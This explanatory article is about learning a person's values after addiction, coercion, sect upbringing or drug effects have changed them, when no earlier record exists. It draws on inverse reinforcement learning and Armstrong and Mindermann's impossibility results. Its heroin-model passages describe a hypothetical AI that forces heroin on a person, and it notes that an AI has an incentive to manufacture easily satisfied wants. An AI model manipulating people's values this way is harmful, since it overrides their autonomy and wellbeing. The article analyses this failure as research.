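# Learning a person's values after lasting manipulation, with no record of the values before it

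## Changed values and no record of the earlier ones

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person values from what they do and say, so that an AI system can act on it. The learner is whoever does the inferring, usually the AI system, though a doctor or a judge can be in the same position. Researchers have had trouble defining "values" from the start, and Sotala writes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values.

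Learning a person's values is harder when addiction, coercion, a closed upbringing or a personality-altering drug produced them. Manipulation here means any influence that forms or changes values by bypassing the person's own reasoning, and people often disagree about whether a given case counts. If nobody recorded what the person valued beforehand, the learner sees only the later behaviour and has to decide how far to trust it.

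### How a learner infers values

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes these principles. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses its use in self-driving cars, where engineers infer from expert driving what good drivers care about, and the car then applies the result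 on roads that are new to it.

This works only if a person's behaviour reflects their values reasonably well. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give a mild example where it does not, in which a viewer tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. A system that treats every early choice as a settled preference will recommend the wrong films.

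Most methods allow for some error. They commonly assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises this assumption. Under it, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the expected value of the choice to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose a woman can spend an evening getting opioids or seeing her sister, and she gets the opioids nine times in ten. With β at 1, the learner concludes that the drug is worth about 2.2 units more to her than the visit, since exp(2.2) is about nine. With β at 0.5, the difference is about 4.4. With any positive β, the learner concludes that she values the drug more than seeing her sister.

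To reach that conclusion, the learner needs a different planner, which is a model of how a person turns values into actions, errors included. The formula above is one planner, and "craving wins most evenings, whatever she values" is another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward function, so the learner also needs an assumption that doesn't come from behaviour.

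### What an earlier record adds

A baseline is a record of the person's values from before the manipulation. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine someone who behaves one way when left alone and another way after an AI system intervenes, for example with propaganda or a drug injection. A learner that knows both patterns can hold the earlier reward function fixed and treat the later behaviour as forced. It can then measure the harm as the gap between the later behaviour's score under the earlier reward function and the best available score.

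The learner still has to assume that the manipulation changed the person's values. *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, describes an AI that can either force heroin on a person or leave the person alone. People given heroin by force desperately seek more of it, and people left alone mildly avoid it. The AI begins more than 90% sure that heroin is bad for the person, so it does nothing. Then it learns how people react in both conditions. Because it still treats every reaction as rational, it concludes that the person wants heroin strongly if forced to take it and slightly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Forcing heroin on the person now scores higher than doing nothing, so the additional data leads the AI to administer the drug. To avoid this, the AI needed to assume that the drug overwrites what the person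 wanted, which it could not have learned from any amount of observation.

A baseline can reveal a change that would otherwise stay hidden. *Individual differences in approach-avoidance aptitude* describes an experiment by Bódi and colleagues on people with Parkinson's disease who had never taken medication for it. They took personality tests before treatment and again after 12 weeks on pramipexole and ropinirole, drugs that imitate dopamine. Before treatment they scored lower on novelty seeking than healthy people, but after 12 weeks the two groups' scores were indistinguishable. A clinician who met these patients only at the second test would have seen ordinary scores and had no reason to suspect a change. The date of the baseline also matters, because the disease may already have changed the patients before the first test.

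*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates being shown it at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards. A system that scores everything by Bob's initial values will never show him the material if it starts learning his values before the change. If it starts afterwards, with no record of his earlier values, it will show him the material forever, because it takes his "initial" values to be the ones he had when it started.

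A personal assistant that had known Bob for years might still have no record of his earlier values, depending on how it keeps its notes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, all at Google DeepMind, 2026) models the assistant's picture of its user as a running average. Each new picture is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the user's present values. With λ at 0.1, the initial picture carries less than a tenth of the weight after 22 updates, so the baseline is lost unless someone saved an early copy. A lower λ preserves the baseline for longer, but the assistant in this model also draws its user towards the picture it holds, so an old picture can hold back people who have changed for good reasons.

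### Four cases

The people below are invented. In each case, an AI assistant first meets the person after the influence has changed their values, and must decide which of their apparent values to serve.

- A woman of 40 has been dependent on opioids since she was 13. Getting them takes most of her time and money. Some days she says she wants to stop, and on others that the drug is the one good thing in her life.
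- A prisoner came out of years of coercive persuasion with a new creed. His old letters and friends are gone. He remembers his former self as selfish and lost.
- A man has lived in a closed sect since birth. He has never known another way of life, and he wants to give the sect his savings.
- A patient spent years on a drug that nobody monitored for effects on personality. The patient now gambles and gets bored easily, lives alone, and has a feeling of having changed without being able to say how.

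These people lack a baseline for different reasons. The patient certainly had values before the treatment, but nobody wrote them down. There is a fact about what those values were, and other evidence might reveal it, such as bank statements, a former colleague's account, or the later lives of similar people who never took the drug. A spouse might have been the best source. *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reports interviews in which some patients had noticed a change in their character but could not put it into words, and thought their spouses could explain it better.

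The prisoner can still report his earlier values from memory, but the influence may have reshaped that memory too, so it is unclear how far to believe him. People's memory of their own former views is unreliable even without coercion. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, studied students who had stated their views on matters such as whether spanking is effective. Two months later, according to Grand Valley State University's *Do you remember changing your mind*, students with views towards either end of the scale read an article for or against their position, gave their view again on a nine-point scale, and tried to recall their original view. Students who read an article against their position moved towards the middle, and then remembered their old view as much closer to the new one than it had been.

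The same drift appears outside the laboratory. German respondents described their attitudes to the pandemic in 2020 and tried to recall those answers at the end of 2022. *Learning from the past* reports that vaccinated people overestimated how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people underestimated it. Neither study involved anything like years in a cell, so they don't show how large the distortion would be for the prisoner. In both studies, the researchers could detect the error only because they had kept the earlier answers, which a learner dealing with the prisoner does not have.

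The man from the sect had no earlier values to record, because he was an infant when the teaching first reached him. A learner can only estimate what he would have come to value had he grown up elsewhere, and there are many possible upbringings to consider. The woman falls somewhere between him and the patient. She had values at 12, and a diary from that year would record them, but they were a child's values and would very likely have changed by the time she was 40, even without opioids.

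### Overriding, replacing and forming

An influence overrides values when it makes people act against values they still have. It replaces values when the earlier ones are lost and others take their place. It forms values when it supplies a person's first ones. Armstrong and Mindermann use "overriding" for nearly every kind of manipulation, including propaganda and brain surgery. The narrower sense is more useful here because it covers only the case in which the original values still exist to be found.

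The woman's case is the hardest to classify. On days when she wants to stop, the drug seems to override her values. If she now cares most about the drug, it has replaced those values. And because she began at 13, opioids may have helped form the only adult values she has ever had. Scientists and philosophers disagree about which description fits addiction in general, and more than one could be true of her.

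The prisoner is the standard example of replacing a person's values, but many researchers doubt that captors can install a creed. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed American prisoners of war after the Korean War and found that their thinking returned to normal soon after they came home. American courts have consistently rejected expert testimony about brainwashing. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki replied that too many people describe such experiences in interviews for the accounts to be baseless. A sceptic can say that the prisoner's creed is either a habit of outward obedience, in which case he still has his old values, or a conviction he reached for his own reasons, in which case he was not manipulated.

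The sect clearly formed the man's values, but whether it manipulated him is disputed. Every child takes on values before being able to weigh them. Some critics of religion call any religious upbringing indoctrination, while others use the word only for teaching that the pupil must not question. On the second view, it matters a good deal whether anyone in the sect ever let him question what he was taught.

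The patient's values could have been overridden or replaced, depending on whether the gambling horrifies the patient or simply seems like fun. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* links drugs that raise or imitate dopamine to impulsivity and, in some patients, to gambling and heavy spending. But these drugs can also relieve apathy, and Parkinson's disease itself is associated with caution and little interest in novelty. If the patient was taking the drug for Parkinson's, some of the change may be a return to how the patient was before the disease. A learner that treated every effect of the drug as damage would mistake those restored values for corrupted ones.

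### Three questions that are easy to run together

There are three separate questions here. The first is what the person would have valued without the influence, which is a question of cause and effect. These values are called the person's counterfactual values. The second is which values are the person's own now, which is a philosophical question. The third is how to treat the person, which also depends on consent, harm to others and what the helper's role permits.

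Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose a learner could show that the man from the sect would have been a cheerful atheist if another family had adopted him. It would not follow that atheism is really his view and the faith he has lived by for decades is not. Similarly, a hospital would not be free to ignore the diet the prisoner's creed prescribes, even if the creed turned out not to be his own.

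Even with a complete record and no manipulation, an assistant still has to decide how to treat a person's changed values. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant knows exactly what she wanted at both times but must still decide which request to follow. Their example of Bob shows that a formal description of the situation does not settle the question either. When the mathematics stays the same but the story about the influence changes, people's judgements shift, and in some versions the influence seems beneficial.

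One popular answer is to serve the values a person would have if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people are learning about the world or themselves. They argue that it gives no guidance when preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

The woman may not have a single set of sober values to serve. She might be sober a week after her last dose, after two years without one, or in a life where she never started, and she might want different things in each case. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give reasons to expect this of anyone. People hold momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are and more abstract values at once, and these can conflict. Hunger and scarcity alter what people want, and the wording of a question does too. For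 example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear the survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. A learner that interviews her on a sober morning therefore partly shapes the answer it gets. The problem is probably worst for wants and goals. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which abstract values such as security and benevolence stay fairly stable over time, so her sober selves may agree that her sister matters but disagree about whether to enter treatment this month.

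## What behaviour alone can show

Behaviour is good evidence of what a person will do next, but much weaker evidence of what the person values. A learner might still prefer to draw its conclusions from behaviour, because an interview partly shapes the answers it gets. The heroin model from the previous section, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a numerical example of how this can fail.

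### The heroin model in numbers

The AI can force heroin on a person or leave the person alone. It considers five possible reactions, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it, and makes the wrong choice only after it learns how people react.

The AI considers five simple candidates for what the person values, from strongly liking heroin to strongly disliking it. Each candidate scores the AI's two options. Under strong liking, forcing heroin on the person scores 2 and leaving them alone scores −2. Under mild dislike, the scores are −1 and 1. The AI also considers candidates in which the person's values depend on what the AI does. In one, the person strongly wants heroin once forced to take it but mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Forcing then scores 2 and leaving alone scores 1, because the person gets what they want either way and wants it more strongly after the heroin. There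 are 25 candidates in all.

The AI begins with a 45% probability that the person mildly dislikes heroin and a 45% probability that they strongly dislike it. Even if the remaining 10% is all on the person strongly liking it, forcing heroin on them scores 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. Leaving them alone scores +1.15, so the AI does that.

Suppose the AI knows that people strongly seek heroin after being forced to take it and mildly avoid it otherwise. If people are rational, only one of the 25 candidates fits this behaviour, the one in which their wants change in the same way. Forcing them to take heroin then scores 2 and not forcing them scores 1, so the AI wrongly chooses to force them, even though it predicts their behaviour perfectly.

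The AI goes wrong because of the planner it assumes. Suppose it assumed instead that anyone forced to take heroin will strongly seek more, whatever they value. That seeking would then have a probability of 1 under every candidate, so it would not change the AI's beliefs. The only evidence would be that people left alone mildly avoid heroin. Five candidates fit that evidence, and leaving the person alone scores 1 under all of them, while forcing scores about −0.45 at best. Both planners predict the same behaviour, so watching people could not have corrected the AI.

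Treating every such pattern as manipulation would also be a mistake. Someone who is given a single sock will look for another, even if they had no interest in socks before. If a drug did nothing except relieve its own withdrawal symptoms, people would have no reason to start taking it but a good reason to continue once they had. The woman who depends on opioids may be partly in this position. On some days she may be seeking the drug to avoid being ill, which would make sense under almost any values she might have had.

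### Feast or heroin

In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. Without the injection, the person chooses to enjoy a huge feast. After it, the person chooses more heroin. There are three candidate reward functions:

- Pleasure: heroin scores 1 and the feast scores 1/3.
- Enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people would commonly endorse as genuine: the feast scores 1/2 and heroin scores 0.
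- Twisted: the pleasure scores apply after an injection and the enjoyment scores apply otherwise.

There are also two candidate planners. The rational planner always picks the option with the higher score. The overridden planner does the same if there was no injection, but after an injection it picks heroin regardless of the reward function. Two planners and three reward functions make six pairs.

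| Planner | Reward | Predicted choice after injection | Predicted choice without injection | Fits both observations | Fits behaviour after injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No | Yes |
| Rational | Enjoyment | Feast | Feast | No | No |
| Rational | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes | Yes |
| Overridden | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No | Yes |
| Overridden | Enjoyment | Heroin | Feast | Yes | Yes |
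| Overridden | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes | Yes |

A learner that has seen the person in both conditions can rule out the pleasure reward, because someone who valued pleasure would have chosen heroin over the feast even without an injection. Three pairs remain once it also rules out a rational person who values enjoyment, since that person would have gone to the feast after the injection.

A learner that arrives after the injection can check only one prediction per pair, and five pairs pass that check. It can rule out only a rational person who values enjoyment, so it can no longer rule out someone who would have preferred heroin all along.

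Armstrong measures overriding by regret, which is, as before, the gap between the best available score and the score of what the person does. If the person values enjoyment and has the overridden planner, the best choice after an injection is the feast, which scores 1/2, but the person chooses heroin, which scores 0. The regret is 1/2, so the AI should not inject. Under the twisted reward, heroin is the best choice after an injection, so the regret is 0 and the AI should inject, for a score of 1 instead of 1/2. The regret after an injection is also 0 under the pleasure reward. Regret therefore shows no harm under four of the five pairs open to the late learner.

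A learner that has seen both conditions can identify the reward and planner by assuming only that the injection leaves the person's reward function unchanged. That rules out the twisted reward, so only the enjoyment reward with the overridden planner still fits. Under the same assumption, the late learner must still consider the pleasure reward with either planner and the enjoyment reward with the overridden one. Even if it also assumes that the injection overrides choice, it can't tell whether the reward is pleasure or enjoyment. Without a baseline, the learner needs more than these two assumptions to reach the same conclusion.

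The learner also cannot simply go with whichever reward seems likelier. If it is unsure between the twisted and enjoyment rewards, injecting has the higher expected score once the twisted reward's probability exceeds one half. If heroin after an injection scored 10 instead of 1, a probability just over 5% would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that an AI able to choose what people will want has a reason to choose wants that are very easy to satisfy. Even a small probability that these wants count as real can then outweigh everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an enormous reward justifies belief in God.

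Regret also has no natural zero as a measure of manipulation. People plan badly even without interference, so an AI that merely fails to help them counts as overriding them. An AI that took a muddled person's decisions away could lower the regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Armstrong has suggested a related test of whether the person would behave differently if they valued different things. An incompetent person would, though never very effectively, while a person whose choices the drug completely controls would behave the same way whatever they valued.

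### Influence of different strengths

Most influences are weaker than the injection. The following illustration allows for different strengths, using invented numbers and no published model. Let p be the probability that a person would seek the drug on a given day if only their own values determined their behaviour. Let k be the strength of the influence, defined as the share of days, from 0 to 1, on which it makes the person seek the drug. Their own values determine their behaviour on the other days, so the overall probability of seeking the drug on a given day is k + (1 − k)p.

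Suppose the woman seeks opioids on 95% of days. This fits k = 0.5 and p = 0.9, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. It fits k = 0.944 and p = 0.1 just as well, because 0.944 + 0.056 × 0.1 is also about 0.95. If left to her own values, she would mostly choose the drug in the first case and rarely choose it in the second. Every k from 0 to 0.95 has some p that fits. A longer record would give a more precise estimate of the 95% but would not separate these explanations.

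Things improve if the learner knows k. Suppose that p is either 0.9 or 0.1 and the learner wants to know which.

| Strength of influence | What one act of seeking shows | What one act of avoiding shows |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | Favours p = 0.9 by 9 to 1 | Favours p = 0.1 by 9 to 1 |
| k = 0.5 | Favours p = 0.9 by 1.7 to 1 | Favours p = 0.1 by 9 to 1 |
| k = 0.9 | Favours p = 0.9 by 1.09 to 1 | Favours p = 0.1 by 9 to 1 |
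| k = 1 | Nothing | Never happens |

At k = 0.5, the probability of seeking is 0.95 if p is 0.9 and 0.55 if p is 0.1, which gives the ratio of 1.7. As the influence grows, seeking becomes more likely whatever p is, so the learner can infer less from it. The probability of avoiding is (1 − k)(1 − p), and the factor (1 − k) cancels when the learner compares the two values of p. Avoiding is therefore nine times as likely if p is 0.1 as if p is 0.9. This ratio is the same for any k below 1, so the learner doesn't need to know k.

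Suppose the woman seeks the drug on 19 of 20 days and avoids it on the other. This record favours p = 0.9 over p = 0.1 by about 3,600 to 1 if k is 0.5, but favours p = 0.1 by nearly 4 to 1 if k is 0.944. The learner's view of her values therefore depends almost entirely on k, which the learner cannot get from her behaviour. The evidence from a single act of avoiding does not depend on k, but a strong influence makes such acts rare. At k = 0.99, even someone with p = 0.1 would avoid the drug on fewer than one day in a hundred.

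### Acts against the influence

Economists use the same idea to study choices that depend on irrelevant details, such as which box on a form is already ticked. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. If customers must opt in, 40% allow it. If they must opt out, 65% do. People who allow it when they have to opt in, or refuse when they have to opt out, have chosen against the default. If defaults never push people towards the other option, these people would have made the same choice under either policy. They make up 40% + 35% = 75% of customers, and 40 out of every 75 of them, or 53%, want to share their data. Among all customers, including those who follow the default, the share who prefer to allow it is between 40% and 65%.

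To reach these figures, Goldin and Reck need four assumptions, and each can fail in a case of manipulation.

- The influence pushes only one way. If the woman stayed away from opioids because her dealer was in jail, or because a probation officer was waiting outside, her avoidance would reveal little about her values.
- Consistent choices reflect preferences. Goldin and Reck note that their method fails if people make the same mistake under every default the researcher observes. A late learner sees people under one condition only, with the influence present.
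- The influence leaves preferences alone. This holds if the influence overrides values but not if it replaces them. If the prisoner skips one of his new creed's rituals, he may reveal something about what he values now, but not what he valued before his captivity.
- Who faces which default has nothing to do with what people prefer. Nobody assigns people to opioids or sects at random, and someone with a taste for the drug may have been more likely to become dependent on it.

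Goldin and Reck show that without the first assumption, most people could choose one option under both defaults even though most prefer the other.

### Simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a learner could choose between pairs of planner and reward function in the same way. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, whereas real learners have to guess at much of this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined about its picture of the world, and what range of actions the agent might therefore take when circumstances change.

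Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then describe three absurd pairs that fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- The person values nothing, and the planner is just a list of what they do in each situation.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate score.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate score.

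A program for any of these pairs needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Every pair that fits the behaviour must be able to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than these. A learner that favoured simpler pairs could easily choose one of them.

A second problem is that reversing both the reward function and the planner in the correct pair leaves behaviour unchanged. Everything the person likes becomes something they dislike, but the planner now acts against the reward function, so the two reversals cancel out. For example, a woman who loves her sister and usually treats her well behaves identically to one who hates her sister and consistently acts against that hatred. The two descriptions are about equally simple, since the reversals add only a few symbols to the program, but a helper would treat the two women in opposite ways.

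The result assumes a reasonable programming language, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the highest score. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is written as a single character, and that pair would then be the simplest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the pair in which the person values nothing still does well on such a measure, and so do the other two if the planner can read the reward function's code.

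Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any pair people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair would have to specify the exact size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. The learner would need all this information in addition to the behaviour.

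### Replies to the result

Critics of the conjecture point out that a complicated brain generates human behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the reasonable pair. They add that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists still rely on it, even though one could divide the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws in equally silly ways, for example with an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that happens afterwards.

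This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the problem of the reversed pair. A physicist who only wants predictions can ignore the difference between two descriptions that predict the same events, but the learner has to act on the reward function, and the two reward functions call for opposite actions. A deeper doubt is whether people contain anything like a reward function. Armstrong accepts that a pair is a way of describing someone in order to help them, not a natural fact about the world. If so, a rule for choosing short programs is even less likely to find the description that helpers need.

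Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that nobody can derive from observation. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One example is that someone who fails to reach a goal usually did not want to fail. But the assumptions are least secure where a learner of manipulated values needs them most. Almost everyone would accept that a secret injection of heroin overrides a person's choices, while far fewer would say the same of a religious upbringing. A learner that assumed a religious upbringing overrides choices would have decided the case of the man from the sect before observing anything.

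Another answer is to examine how the person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, but they differ in whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

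To read a procedure this way, we have to know what its parts stand for. That is easy in a program whose variables have labels such as "cards", but hard in a brain. The next section covers how far brain scans and people's own reports can help identify those parts in addiction.

A more modest response is partial identification, in which a researcher reports every answer that the evidence and some defensible assumptions allow, as Goldin and Reck do with their range of 40% to 65%. A learner could likewise keep every pair it cannot rule out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports this approach, arguing that all ambiguity cannot realistically be removed from inverse reinforcement learning, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Whether the remaining range is useful depends on the decision. In the feast example, the late learner has to decide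 whether to offer the person heroin or the feast, and its five pairs disagree about which to offer.

### Recent work on recovering values from choices

Work since 2025 has made the limits more exact. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that some ambiguity remains even when the learner has the right planner. The learner can raise the score of being in some state and lower the score of every action that leads there by the matching amount without changing the behaviour it predicts, however much data it has. If the person discounts each future step by a tenth, for example, the learner could add 10 points to every moment the woman spends in withdrawal and take 9 from every step that leads into it. It could not tell from her choices alone which scoring was correct. This is a milder problem than an unknown planner, because both scorings recommend the same behaviour in her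 present circumstances. They can recommend different behaviour if her circumstances change, for example if she enters treatment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a person who learns from their mistakes, so that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. A learner can discover which option is best for this person by watching them, and in the simplest setting can do so by copying their latest choice. But no method can reliably discover how much better that option is than the others. The learner is also only guaranteed to find the best option if the person's mistakes fade. For a woman who has sought opioids for 27 years, copying her latest choice would just mean recommending opioids.

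A learner may get no warning that its model of the person's behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its method still produces a well-defined reward function when the model is wrong, but that function need not be the person's own. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that in some settings even a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the result. The usual assumption of noisy rationality leads to the right recommendations only if people take the best action more often than any other, so it would fail for someone who acts against her values nine evenings in ten.

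One proposed repair is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for language models that learn from people's ratings. It lowers β, the measure of how reliably people choose what they prefer, wherever a bias is likely. Suppose the woman chooses opioids over seeing her sister on 90 of 100 days with cravings and on 20 of 100 days without. With β at 1 throughout, the learner's estimate is that she slightly prefers opioids, by 0.2 units. With β at 0.1 on the days with cravings, the estimate is that she prefers seeing her sister, by about 1.1 units. But someone has to decide which days to trust less, and the repair works here only because there are days without cravings to learn from.

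Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can tell that a person is biased. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and the observer sees only the choices. A biased user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to succeed at a rate of uμ + v(1 − μ). The biased user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options truly succeed at the apparent rates, so the observer can only guess whether the user is biased. With u = 1 and v = k, this formula matches the one in the illustration above, though it describes what people perceive rather than what they choose.

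Biechy and colleagues find a way to detect confirmation bias from behaviour. People with this bias discount bad results more heavily the surer they already are. If the observer makes a user's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one tends to persist. The test can be useless when the bias does not depend on what the user believes. For instance, if a user with such a bias never mistakes a failure for a success, they see the same run of failures as an unbiased user.

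The test also seems hard to apply to manipulated people. An assistant that secretly made someone's drug or religious practice fail would be manipulating them again. And a person who persisted might only be misjudging the results, which would not show what they value.

Researchers have recovered people's preferences from their choices in some settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer what travellers care about, such as time, distance and scenery. Recommendations based on these inferred preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The routes travellers choose are probably close enough to what they want for the method to work.

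In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had participants repeatedly choose between two ways of dividing payoffs with another player. After comparing 526 possible formulas, the researchers used these choices to estimate how much each participant cared about their own gain, the other player's gain and inequality between the two. Most participants gave some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own.

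A single generous choice could come from kindness or guilt, so to infer values from behaviour, Stanley and colleagues need many varied choices, a formula for what people value, and a rule that people are more likely to choose options the formula rates higher. They also warn that if the formula has no separate term for altruism, concern for others will look like a dislike of inequality. In the four cases, the effects of craving or of fear of one's former captors would likewise look like values if the formula had no terms for them.

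A learner can include such terms and estimate them together with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing a repeated game, allowing for imprecise decisions, short-sighted planning, occasional lapses and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. This is better than treating every choice as deliberate, because uncertainty about the errors carries over into the estimated preferences. But the learner can only detect the kinds of error its model includes.

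Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the need for such a list. They train a system on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function that produced it, and the system learns to infer the reward function from the behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, it can do this even from very poor performances. No theorem rules this out, because the examples supply knowledge that behaviour alone lacks. However, the new behaviour has to come from the same source as the examples. To use the method on the prisoner, a learner would need examples from people who had been through similar captivity and whose true values somebody already knew.

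## Whether addiction changes values or overrides them

A learner studying addiction can draw on more evidence than a person's choices. Researchers have asked drug users how much they want a drug and how much they enjoy it, scanned their brains, offered them cash in place of a dose, and paid them to stay abstinent. A learner could in principle gather most of this about the woman who has been dependent on opioids since she was 13. How it should interpret the results depends on what addiction does to people, and researchers disagree about that.

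### Four accounts of continued drug use

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addiction can be rational. In their model, which Redish (2021) summarises in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, people always choose the option they value most, but a drug becomes more valuable to them the more of it they have taken. They become addicted when this growth outweighs the harm the drug does. Suppose the woman always values an evening with her sister at 3, while she valued an evening on opioids at 1 at first and values it at 5 after years of use. In this model, she makes no mistake when she now picks the drug, and a learner is right to conclude that she values it more than seeing her sister.

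The model also suggests that we can estimate what she would have preferred without opioids by setting her past use to zero. In this invented example, the drug would then be worth 1 and her sister's company 3. A real learner would have to estimate the drug's value at zero past use without ever having seen her choose as an adult with no history of opioid use. Becker and Murphy also assume that users take into account how today's dose will change their future tastes, which is hard to believe of a 13-year-old.

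The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu also take drug users' choices seriously, but they assume less foresight. On their "liberal" account, addictive desires are strong but otherwise ordinary, and nobody has shown that people who act on them have lost their autonomy. Great sacrifices alone would not show it, since, as Redish points out, people sometimes admire those who make them, such as the gymnast Kerri Strug, who vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics. If the liberal account is right, a learner should give the woman's desire for opioids the same weight as any other desire of equal strength. It should also consider that she may say she wants to stop because the people around her disapprove.

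*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) restates a theory in which choices are much less informative. The theory distinguishes liking, the pleasure a drug gives, from "wanting", a pull towards the drug that reminders of it can trigger. In vulnerable people, repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system overreact to these reminders, so wanting grows without any increase in liking. This change can last for years after the last dose. If this has happened to the woman, her choices show how strongly opioids pull her, which may be far out of proportion to how much she enjoys them.

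The theory does not apply to everyone who uses drugs. Robinson and Berridge note that only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many people who abuse drugs when young stop on their own in their 30s or 40s. A woman who is still dependent at 40 is more likely to be sensitised, but her age doesn't prove that she is.

A fourth possibility is that her judgment itself changes as the drug comes within reach. Redish explains how this can happen to anyone for whom a reward of size r that is d days away has a present value of r / (1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a dose on Saturday is worth 40, and staying sober brings a benefit worth 100 four days later. On Monday, five days before the dose, the dose is worth about 7 (40/6) and the later benefit is worth 10 (100/10). On Saturday the dose is worth 40 and the benefit only 20. The woman would sincerely judge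 on Monday that she should stay sober, then on Saturday, just as sincerely, that she should take the dose. A learner could not use her stated judgment to correct her choices, because the two change together.

These accounts can overlap. Robinson and Berridge accept that people with addictions make choices and often resist. They compare addiction to starvation: a starving person may refuse food many times, but few would refuse it every time. They call this a motivational compulsion and say it "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". A strong enough pull could therefore also change what the woman thinks is best at that moment.

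### Wanting without liking

The distinction between wanting and liking comes from experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that handle reward. The rats stopped eating, drinking or seeking any other reward, but they licked their lips as usual when a sweet solution reached their mouths. Researchers have also produced the opposite pattern by stimulating part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. These rats kept going back to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

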